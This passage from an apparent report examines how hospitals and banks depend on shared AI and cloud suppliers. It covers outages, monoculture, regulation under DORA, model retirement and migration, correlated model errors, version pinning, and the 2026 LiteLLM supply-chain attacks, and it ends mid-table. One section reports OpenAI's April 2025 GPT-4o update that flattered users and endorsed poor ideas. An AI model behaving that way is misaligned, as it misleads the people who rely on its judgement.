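The Cloudflare outage is a clear example of a hidden shared dependency in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, but both used Cloudflare to filter and speed up traffic to their websites. A customer who used Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both because of one faulty file, even though an index based on model developers would have counted two suppliers.

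Google's London outage affected only one of the three zones that house its machines there. Customers can spread a service across zones so that it survives the loss of one. The organisations that went down had presumably kept something essential in the failed zone, or relied on a supplier that had. ITPro reports that Revolut's customers couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Google hadn't yet published its full analysis at that point, and Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026) describes the cause only as a power outage.

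Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to one group, had trouble in both the AWS outage of 2025 and the Google outage of 2026. A bank that uses one cloud for some functions and another for the rest is exposed to the failures of both. Using two clouds protects the bank only where each can take over the other's work.

Services that share no supplier can still fail at the same time. If one chatbot goes down, as the four best-known ones all did on 3 September 2026, its users may rush to the others and overload them.

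Third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The other two-thirds would presumably remain even if every bank had perfectly diversified suppliers.

### Are large suppliers safer?

Defenders of concentration argue that a large supplier is better run and better secured than the alternatives. This is plausible for a hospital that would otherwise run its own server with two overworked technicians. AWS or Google can afford round-the-clock security staff, spare power and several data centres per city. A hospital that uses one model for four tools also has only one company to vet and one data agreement to negotiate.

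Large suppliers can have poor security. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used one stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. A US review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. A small supplier could have made the same mistakes, but its key would have given access to fewer mailboxes, and attackers would have had less reason to steal it.

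Sharing a supplier can leave patients worse off even if that supplier is more reliable. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each use a different supplier, and each supplier is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. Each hospital loses about 88 hours a year, but three or more are down at once for only about one hour a year. If all ten move to a large supplier that is down half as often, each hospital's loss falls to 44 hours, so the move is sensible for each of them. But all ten are now down during the same 44 hours. If neighbouring hospitals can take over urgent work from at most two of the ten, the time when they can't cover all of it rises from about one hour a year to 44.

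A hospital comparing suppliers sees its own downtime halve and has no reason to consider the extra risk to the region. It would also gain little by being the only one to stay with the worse supplier, since the other nine would still fail together. So even if large suppliers are safer for each buyer, they may not be best for the sector. These figures are invented, and a large enough gain in reliability would reverse the conclusion.

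### Algorithmic monoculture

Relying on one supplier can make a group worse off even if the supplier never fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators and the algorithm all make some errors in ranking the candidates. The two evaluators make their errors independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same errors. A randomly chosen firm hires the top person on its list first, and the other firm then hires the highest-ranked person still available on its own list.

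For any level of human accuracy in hiring, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, they hire worse people on average than if both had kept their human evaluators.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as human evaluators. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm does better with its own human evaluator. Choosing second from the shared list would get it only the algorithm's second choice, while its own evaluator may well have a different favourite who is still free. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and a human. If both firms then use the algorithm, each is exactly as well off as a firm that uses a human against a rival with the algorithm. Such a firm does worse than it would against a rival with a human,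 because a more accurate rival takes the good candidates more often. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it, but both remain worse off than if both used humans.

The proof assumes that greater accuracy leads to better hires and that a perfect ranking is possible in the limit. It depends most on two further assumptions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that standard models of ranking error meet these conditions.

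The theorem establishes that a harmful range of accuracy exists, and an algorithm far better than the human evaluators would benefit both firms. The result also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals that screen nurses with the same tool fit the model fairly well, but the hospital group's four tools don't, because writing letters and assigning billing codes involve no such competition. The risk for those tools is that a shared model could make the same mistakes in all four, or change in all four on the same day.

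In a later paper, *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) model a market with many employers and applicants. They also find that a shared algorithm generally selects applicants whom employers value less, but that more applicants get their first choice of employer. Whether monoculture is bad overall therefore depends partly on how one weighs employers' interests against applicants'.

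### How financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating supplier concentration as a risk to a whole sector. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. The three EU financial authorities use these registers to find suppliers on which many firms depend. A supplier can count as critical even if its contracts are small, because the authorities consider the factors listed in Libnanews' *Banks*: how many firms rely on the supplier, how important those firms are, what functions it supports, and how hard it would be to replace.

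The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies on it include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud firms, data centre operators, infrastructure and network providers, and makers of specialised financial technology. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each company. It can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and fine a company that obstructs it. A company can reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can then tell financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

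The UK's critical third parties regime came into force at the same time but took longer to produce a list of suppliers. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* explains that the legal test is whether a supplier's failure could affect the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury decides, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It named four cloud and technology companies, including Google, in July 2026. According to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, a second group of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 brought the total to nine. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* adds that regulators can make and enforce rules specific to these companies. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

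Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to name major AI and cloud suppliers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The EU seems likely to add AI developers to its list. Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, told Reuters in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no date (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Regulators already have some indirect reach because AWS, Microsoft and Google sell access to language models through their clouds, but this doesn't cover models that banks buy directly from developers.

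The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities internationally but has no power to designate suppliers as critical. Its 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, lists dependence on a few outside providers as one vulnerability and the possibility that firms using similar models and data will trade alike as another. A 2025 follow-up found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring either vulnerability.

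Supervised suppliers can still have outages. Google had one in London three months after the UK designated it for supervision, and the regulators responded by asking for more information. Banks remain responsible for keeping their own services running, and the European Central Bank plans to examine how well they could cope without their cloud suppliers as one of its priorities for 2027 to 2029. Neither regime limits how much of the financial sector one supplier may serve, and neither covers hospitals.

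## Substitution and continuity when a supplier fails or withdraws

If the hosted model behind four of the hospital group's tools became unavailable, something else would have to do its work. After an outage the model comes back, usually within hours, but if its supplier withdraws it, the vendors have to move every tool that called it to another model.

### How suppliers withdraw models

Suppliers retire old models on their own schedule. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares their notice periods. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for models in general release but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 23 October. All requests to a retired model fail after its shutdown date.

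An AI supplier can cut off a software vendor at a few days' notice because a rival might buy that vendor, a risk few of the vendor's customers would think to monitor. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. The press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that host Claude, let customers use their own Anthropic keys and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. Windsurf's users got Claude back after the OpenAI deal collapsed in July and Cognition bought the company.

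The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how people reach the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users missed the old model's manner and complained, and OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Programs that called GPT-4o directly kept working both times, so a hospital that used the model through a vendor's program would have kept it, even if staff at another hospital lost it in ChatGPT.

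To find out how users respond to retirements, Kim searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for changes that moved a program off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a failing product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% is not the share of programs that broke. The search also doesn't cover private code, such as the hospital's vendors would have.

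Longer notice seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. With a year's notice, 13% of programs moved late from OpenAI's Assistants interface, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice. But leaving the Assistants interface meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. And 97% of programs moved late from an OpenAI preview model that read images, despite six months' notice.

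In 14 of the 180 genuine cases that the readers checked, the program hid the error, for example behind an empty result or an apology. One dog-identification program identified every user's dog as a golden retriever. The hospital's message-sorting tool could fail in the same way by marking every message as routine.

### What has to change along with the model

Sometimes a vendor can switch models just by changing the model's name in the code. In Kim's data, programs that just sent prompts needed a median of six new lines. Programs that let the model use tools needed 63, those that fetched stored documents needed 155, and those with a fine-tuned model needed 693, although the last figure comes from only 62 cases. These line counts also leave out much of the work a hospital would have to do.

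The new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. Vendors also tend to write a tool's standing instructions around one model's behavior, such as how it formats answers and when it calls other software. Fine-tuning, including any adapter, doesn't carry over, so the vendor has to repeat the training, which is possible only if it kept the training examples.

Stored documents are a particular problem for the tool that answers questions about hospital policy. To find the right passage, it typically uses an *embedding model*, which turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different embedding models produce incompatible lists, so changing models means processing every stored document again. A small program called a bridge can postpone this reprocessing by translating between the two models' lists.

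Bridges reportedly find 95 to 99% as many of the right passages as full reprocessing would. However, *When the Bill Falls* (2026) finds that they did better than keeping the old model in only one of 15 changes. That comparison assumes the old model is still available. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the tool can no longer turn a new question into the old kind of list, and a bridge that does slightly worse may be good enough until the hospital has reprocessed its documents.

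Tests and approvals come next. The X-ray reader is a medical device, so its vendor may need a regulator's clearance before supplying a version with a different model. For the letter-writing tool, the hospital might have to approve a new company to handle patient data, and a clinician would have to check sample letters again. Staff also have to relearn where the tool goes wrong. A nurse who knows that the old model tended to drop doses from the end of a long note will look there, but the new one may drop them from the middle.

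### How performance changes in a move

Old prompts can work well on a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Of the eleven models that had passed the company's checks on matters such as bias, privacy and cost, two couldn't keep to the required output format, three weren't clearly better than the old model, and one was too slow. The other five, using the old prompt almost unchanged, beat Claude 3 Haiku by about 5 to 13 percentage points on the company's own questions. Rewriting the prompt, by hand or automatically, brought no clear further gain on the model for which the paper reports this comparison. Verint still needed two replacements, because the only model available in every region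 couldn't process files.

Tursio's product turns ordinary questions into database searches. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%. Tursio had meanwhile moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice, so the company had to move again.

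A rise in the average score can hide losses like Tursio's. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested successive OpenAI models on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. Upgrades that raised the average by up to 7.3 percentage points still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A hospital that compared only the average quality of summaries might approve a replacement that had become worse at notes about children. It should compare the two models note by note, and repeat the comparison because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

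Prompts tuned closely to one model are less portable than Verint's. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving one model a prompt tuned for another lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. The effect varies widely. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one model's prompt for solving chess puzzles helped all seven other models, while another model's prompt made five models worse.

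The same is true of the software that runs a model as an agent, which gives it tools and controls what it sees at each step. *VERSE* (2026) found that ten set-ups tuned for a small model gave a different model almost no benefit on average. But *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a set-up tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tried. *VERSE* suggests an explanation that could fit both results, which is that fixes carry over when they address mistakes most models make rather than one model's quirks.

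Switching models in the middle of a job can also affect how well the new model performs. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through series of linked tasks, such as shopping within a budget, and gave the new model the full record of the earlier work. The new model tended to adopt its predecessor's way of working. Weak models generally did better after taking over from strong ones, and strong models did worse after taking over from weak ones. Giving the strong models a summary instead of the full record recovered part of the loss. So if a weaker standby covers for the hospital's main model during an outage, the main model should probably get a summary of the standby's work when it returns.

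These studies give little information about the money or staff time required. Kim counts lines of code, and Casey and colleagues say only that manual evaluation would be prohibitively expensive across their company's products, whose models reach end of life about once a year. Automation can reduce some of the work, but it can't replace a clinician's judgement on whether a summary is safe. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automatically translated prompts matched those of human experts with 97% less manual rewriting, although output formats still needed separate attention.

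### The arithmetic of a second supplier

Suppose each of two suppliers is down with probability *p*. If their outages are independent, both are down with probability *p*². If their outages have correlation *r*, the formula is

P(both down) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

To derive it, let *X* be 1 when the first supplier is down and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* the same way for the second. *XY* is 1 only when both are down, so the probability of a joint outage is the average of *XY*. This equals the product of the separate averages, *p*², plus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. The covariance is *r* times the product of the two standard deviations, each √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the second term is *rp*(1 − *p*).

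With *p* = 1%, a single supplier is down for about 88 hours a year. The table shows what remains with two.

| Correlation *r* | Both down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 27 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

If the suppliers' outages had a correlation of 0.3, the hospital would be without a model for about 30 times as long as if the outages were independent, but only about a third as long as with a single supplier.

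The correlation between suppliers' outages is hard to estimate because joint outages are rare, and because suppliers can share a dependency that customers don't know about, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Cloudflare. It can also change when a supplier changes its own suppliers.

The formula also assumes that the switch to the second supplier always works. If it fails one time in five, perhaps because an access key has expired, the 27 hours become 39. With independent suppliers, the same failure rate raises the figure from less than one hour to 18, so an untested switch can remove most of the benefit of choosing suppliers that have little in common.

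### The case against a second supplier

A second supplier can make an outage much less likely, but it also gives attackers another way in. If each company has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes the hospital's letters, and the breaches are independent, using both nearly doubles the risk, to 1.99%. The hospital can avoid most of the increase by sending the standby supplier only invented letters until it is needed.

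The software that switches between suppliers, such as LiteLLM, is also a target, since it holds the keys to all of them. It may not speed up a move to a new model either. In Kim's data, programs that already had this software moved late from retired models 70% of the time, against 72% for those without it. Kim argues that the software makes the fix smaller, but the median fix was 20 new lines with it and eight without. That may be because the programs that had it were larger.

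The hospital or its vendor would also have to test two models, maintain prompts for both, and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. A team that has the resources for one thorough set of tests may end up with two superficial ones, and in an emergency it would rely on the model it knows less well.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out a second supplier for every tool. Billing codes can wait a day. The case for a second supplier is stronger for the message-sorting tool, since a few hours' delay might leave an urgent message unread, but a nurse could perhaps sort the messages for that long.

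### Whether different models make different mistakes

A standby model can keep a tool running and still repeat the main model's errors. This matters most if the hospital uses a second model to check the first. The outage formula also applies to shared errors. If each model misses an allergy in 1% of notes and the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.01% of notes. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss it in 0.31%.

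Engineers faced the same question about ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with one another. Once each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

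Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though by less than expected in theory.

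Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. Groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. It found that a vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if failures were independent.

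Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some agreement above chance is to be expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but a patient is no safer with a second model that gives the same wrong answer.

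Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that correlations between pairs of models understate how often all of them fail together. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), though the pairwise correlations implied about 2.3%. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17. Buying from a different company helped only a little. In a smaller comparison of 15 models on a mix of subjects, errors correlated at 0.53 within a company's family of models and at 0.46 across families.

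A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which one without knowing the answer.

If two models agree on a summary, the hospital has only weak evidence that it is correct. A check that works differently is less likely to miss the same thing. For allergies, a simple program could search the summary for each allergy listed in the patient's record.

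### Ways to keep working

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it costs | How it decays without drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby supplier | outage or withdrawal of the main model | a second agreement, and prompts and tests for both models | keys expire, and the standby model changes or retires |
| Stored open-weight model | outage or withdrawal of any hosted model, or loss of the internet connection | hardware, and staff to run it | libraries and drivers go out of date, and the staff who set it up leave |
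| Escrow of weights | bankruptcy of a vendor, or the end of a product | an agent's fees, and hardware if the hospital ever needs the model | the deposited copy falls behind the version in use |
| Notice and exit rights | sudden withdrawal, or loss of stored data | negotiation, and perhaps a higher price | notices go to people who have left |
| Manual working | any failure, including several suppliers at once | staff time and slower service | staff lose practice |

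The best way to test a standby supplier is to use it regularly. A vendor that sends the standby 1% of its traffic every day will soon find out if a key has expired or the model is no longer available. However, this exposes real letters to the standby supplier, which the vendor could avoid by testing with invented letters instead.

During an outage, the hospital could probably use the open-weight model behind its summariser to draft letters and sort messages, though less well than the tools built for those jobs. Staff would have to write and test instructions for these tasks beforehand, and check that hardware bought for one tool can handle several on a busy morning.

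Under an escrow agreement, an independent agent holds a copy of the model's weights and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. The deposit also has to include the code that prepares the images and runs the model. The small company that makes the X-ray reader might agree to this. A developer such as OpenAI is unlikely to hand over its most valuable asset for one hospital group. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that doesn't give customers a right to use them. If a government ordered the withdrawal, the agent might not be allowed to release anything.

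Contracts can give customers time to replace a model, though they can't keep it running. Unless the vendor of the letter-writing tool has its own fallback, it can hardly promise the hospital more notice than it gets from the model's supplier. If the supplier gives 60 days and the vendor takes 40 to choose and adapt a replacement, the hospital has 20 left for testing and approvals. The Pentagon, by comparison, allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. It also matters where notices are sent. Kim found programmers who learned of a model's retirement only when their program failed, and notes that a warning to the account that created the key is useless if the account belongs to a former contractor.

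Exit rights cover what happens after a service ends, such as the return of a hospital's data, prompts and test results in a usable form. DORA requires banks to have tested exit plans for services that support their critical functions. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave on no more than two months' notice, though this is less helpful when the supplier is the one withdrawing. For healthcare, the Health Sector Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose their dependencies on third-party AI.

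Manual working is the only arrangement in the table that needs no model, so it would have helped even when four chatbots went down together on 3 September 2026. But it depends on skills that staff may lose. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

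The hospital could test its own staff more cheaply by turning off the message-sorting tool for an afternoon, with extra nurses on hand, and recording how long urgent messages wait.

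## Who controls updates and how an unannounced change is detected

A hosted model can change while it remains in service, and the hospital group may not find out until later. *Update control* is the power to decide when a component changes and to which version. The group has nearly all of this control for the summariser, but the supplier and the vendors have it for the four tools that call a hosted model.

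| Component | Who can change it | How the user can keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's weights | the supplier | request a dated version, until the supplier retires it |
| Supplier's filters and hidden instructions | the supplier | usually impossible |
| Vendor's standing instructions | the vendor | a contract that requires notice |
| Software and chips that run a hosted model | the supplier or its cloud firm | usually impossible |
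| Downloaded weights | only the user | keep the file and its hash |
| Libraries | maintainers publish new versions, and the user's settings decide when to install them | pin the exact version |

A supplier can edit an AI system's filter or hidden instructions in minutes, but new weights take weeks of training and testing. A clinician who notices that the system's drafted letters have become curt can't tell which of these changed.

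### What a pinned version freezes

*Pinning* means fixing the exact version of a component so that it changes only when the user decides. Users can identify a software version by tag or by hash. A tag, such as "v1.86.2" or "latest", is a label that the publisher, or an attacker with the publisher's password, can often move to another file. A hash matches only one file. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends pinning its ready-to-run images by hash. It accepts numbered release tags as a less rigid alternative and advises against using "latest" in production.

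Users of a hosted model can pin only the model name they request. Suppliers commonly offer a general name, which points to whatever version they currently prefer, and a dated name for one particular version. OpenAI's "gpt-4o" has pointed to several versions over time, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one. The dated name should keep the weights fixed, though users must trust the supplier on this. It doesn't normally fix the software and chips that run the weights, or the filters around them, and a change to any of these can alter the answers.

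A pin also expires when the supplier retires the version. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), compiled from the suppliers' own pages on 13 November, lists 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for OpenAI's original GPT-5 family and o3 models. From 1 December, Google is scheduled to redirect requests for two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer ones instead of letting them fail. A vendor's program would keep working, but its answers, speed and costs would change, and no error message would alert the vendor to test the replacement.

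The same can happen to a feature rather than a model. OpenAI plans to remove two older voice modes from ChatGPT on 11 December, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. The company tried to retire one of them in September 2025 but reversed the decision when users objected.

### Staged release, rollback and several keys

In a *staged release*, a new version goes to a small share of users first and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Google Cloud's June 2025 outage was worldwide because faulty data reached every region within seconds.

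The hospital could stage its own updates by giving a new version of the summariser to one ward first. If the new version spoils one note in a thousand, the ward needs to process about 3,000 notes for a 95% chance of getting at least one spoiled note. At 200 notes a day, that takes 15 days, and somebody has to recognise the spoiled note. A staged release is therefore good for catching crashes and frequent errors but poor for catching rare ones.

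*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. The hospital can do this with the summariser if it has kept the old weights and the libraries that worked with them. It can't roll back a hosted model, although a vendor that uses dated names can return to an earlier version that the supplier still offers.

Update systems can also require several people to approve a release. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a design that became The Update Framework, a widely used standard. It divides the signing among four roles. One key or set of keys signs the individual files, another signs a record of which lists of files belong together, and a third frequently re-signs a short notice of the latest version. The holders of the *root* keys, who keep them offline, decide which keys are valid for the other roles. Unlike a program that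 only checks signatures, one that follows this design rejects any version older than the one it has and treats an expired notice as a sign that someone may be withholding updates.

The root role normally needs a minimum number of signatures, such as three out of five, which is the rule that Sigstore, the free signing service, uses for its own root. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is

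10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If all five keys are on one badly protected server that an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting all five. LiteLLM's release process needed two approvals in October 2026, and an attacker got both, starting from one stolen token.

### Faults under an unchanged name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of training changes, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. The standard test results looked good, and the few users who tried the version in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off,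 but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release. Late on 27 April it changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours.

Four months later, customers of Anthropic got worse answers although the company had not changed its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes overlapping faults in the way it ran them:

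- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the way it shared out traffic, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely words come out, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
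- Also on 25 August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. It could drop the most likely word from consideration. Anthropic reversed this change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Anthropic's own tests missed the damage, partly because the model often recovered from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Exposure also depended on the supplier, since two of the three faults never reached customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. Pinning a dated version of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a vendor from any of the faults that affected that model.

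In 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code, its programming tool, which is software built around the model. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it at every turn, so the model kept losing its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April and explained them on 23 April. Programs that called the model directly were unaffected, so the hospital's vendors would have been affected only if they had built on Anthropic's agent toolkit.

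Library updates can introduce faults just as quietly. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two releases of LiteLLM broke the reuse of stored text for customers who ran Claude Code through Amazon. The answers were still correct, but according to LiteLLM the share of requests that could reuse stored text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. In September, a version marked as stable used up the memory of one customer's servers, with one process taking 61 gigabytes. LiteLLM's programmers had written a fix two days before marking that version stable, but included it only in the next one. A customer who pinned the version they had tested would have avoided both faults.

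### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known security flaws. On 19 March attackers took over Trivy's releases. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on the add-on that build systems use to run the scanner. Projects that had pinned one of those tags therefore received malicious code, as did projects that had pinned nothing.

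Five days later, on 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses behind this: all build steps shared one environment, long-lived publishing passwords were available in it, and the scanner was not pinned to a fixed version. On this account, a compromised tool that only needed to read the code could also read the passwords. BoostSecurity found the clean version of the scanner in the build logs it sampled, so how the attackers got in is less certain than the company's explanation suggests.

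The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys. A programming mistake by the attackers led to the discovery of these versions. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the code launched a new copy of Python, which launched the code again, and so on until a researcher's computer ran out of memory. Without that mistake, the releases could have remained available for much longer.

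Reports differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM files stayed up. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives roughly 45. An anonymous page, *LiteLLM Backdoor*, puts the end at 13:25, nearly three hours after the start. The shorter figure has better support, but LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time the index had deleted the files. A hospital searching its records should use that longer period, since the wider search takes little extra work.

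The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the releases exposed about 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports its warning that the figures are a reconstruction and need independent checking.

Anyone who installed LiteLLM that morning without pinning a version could receive a malicious one, as could anyone using another program that depended on LiteLLM without a pin. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to exact versions.

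### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack came through the release process. In its early statements, LiteLLM suspected a recently corrected flaw in its software, but *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked master key. On 27 May, someone at the company put a file containing the key into a public code repository. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

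On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into an internal platform for AI agents. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account, with all of the owner's permissions. With the token, the attacker ran jobs in the company's repositories that revealed further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then wanted the release process to fetch its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

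LiteLLM had tightened its releases after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the main measures, and Jensen and Wang's account shows how most of them fared.

| Safeguard in place after March | What happened in October |
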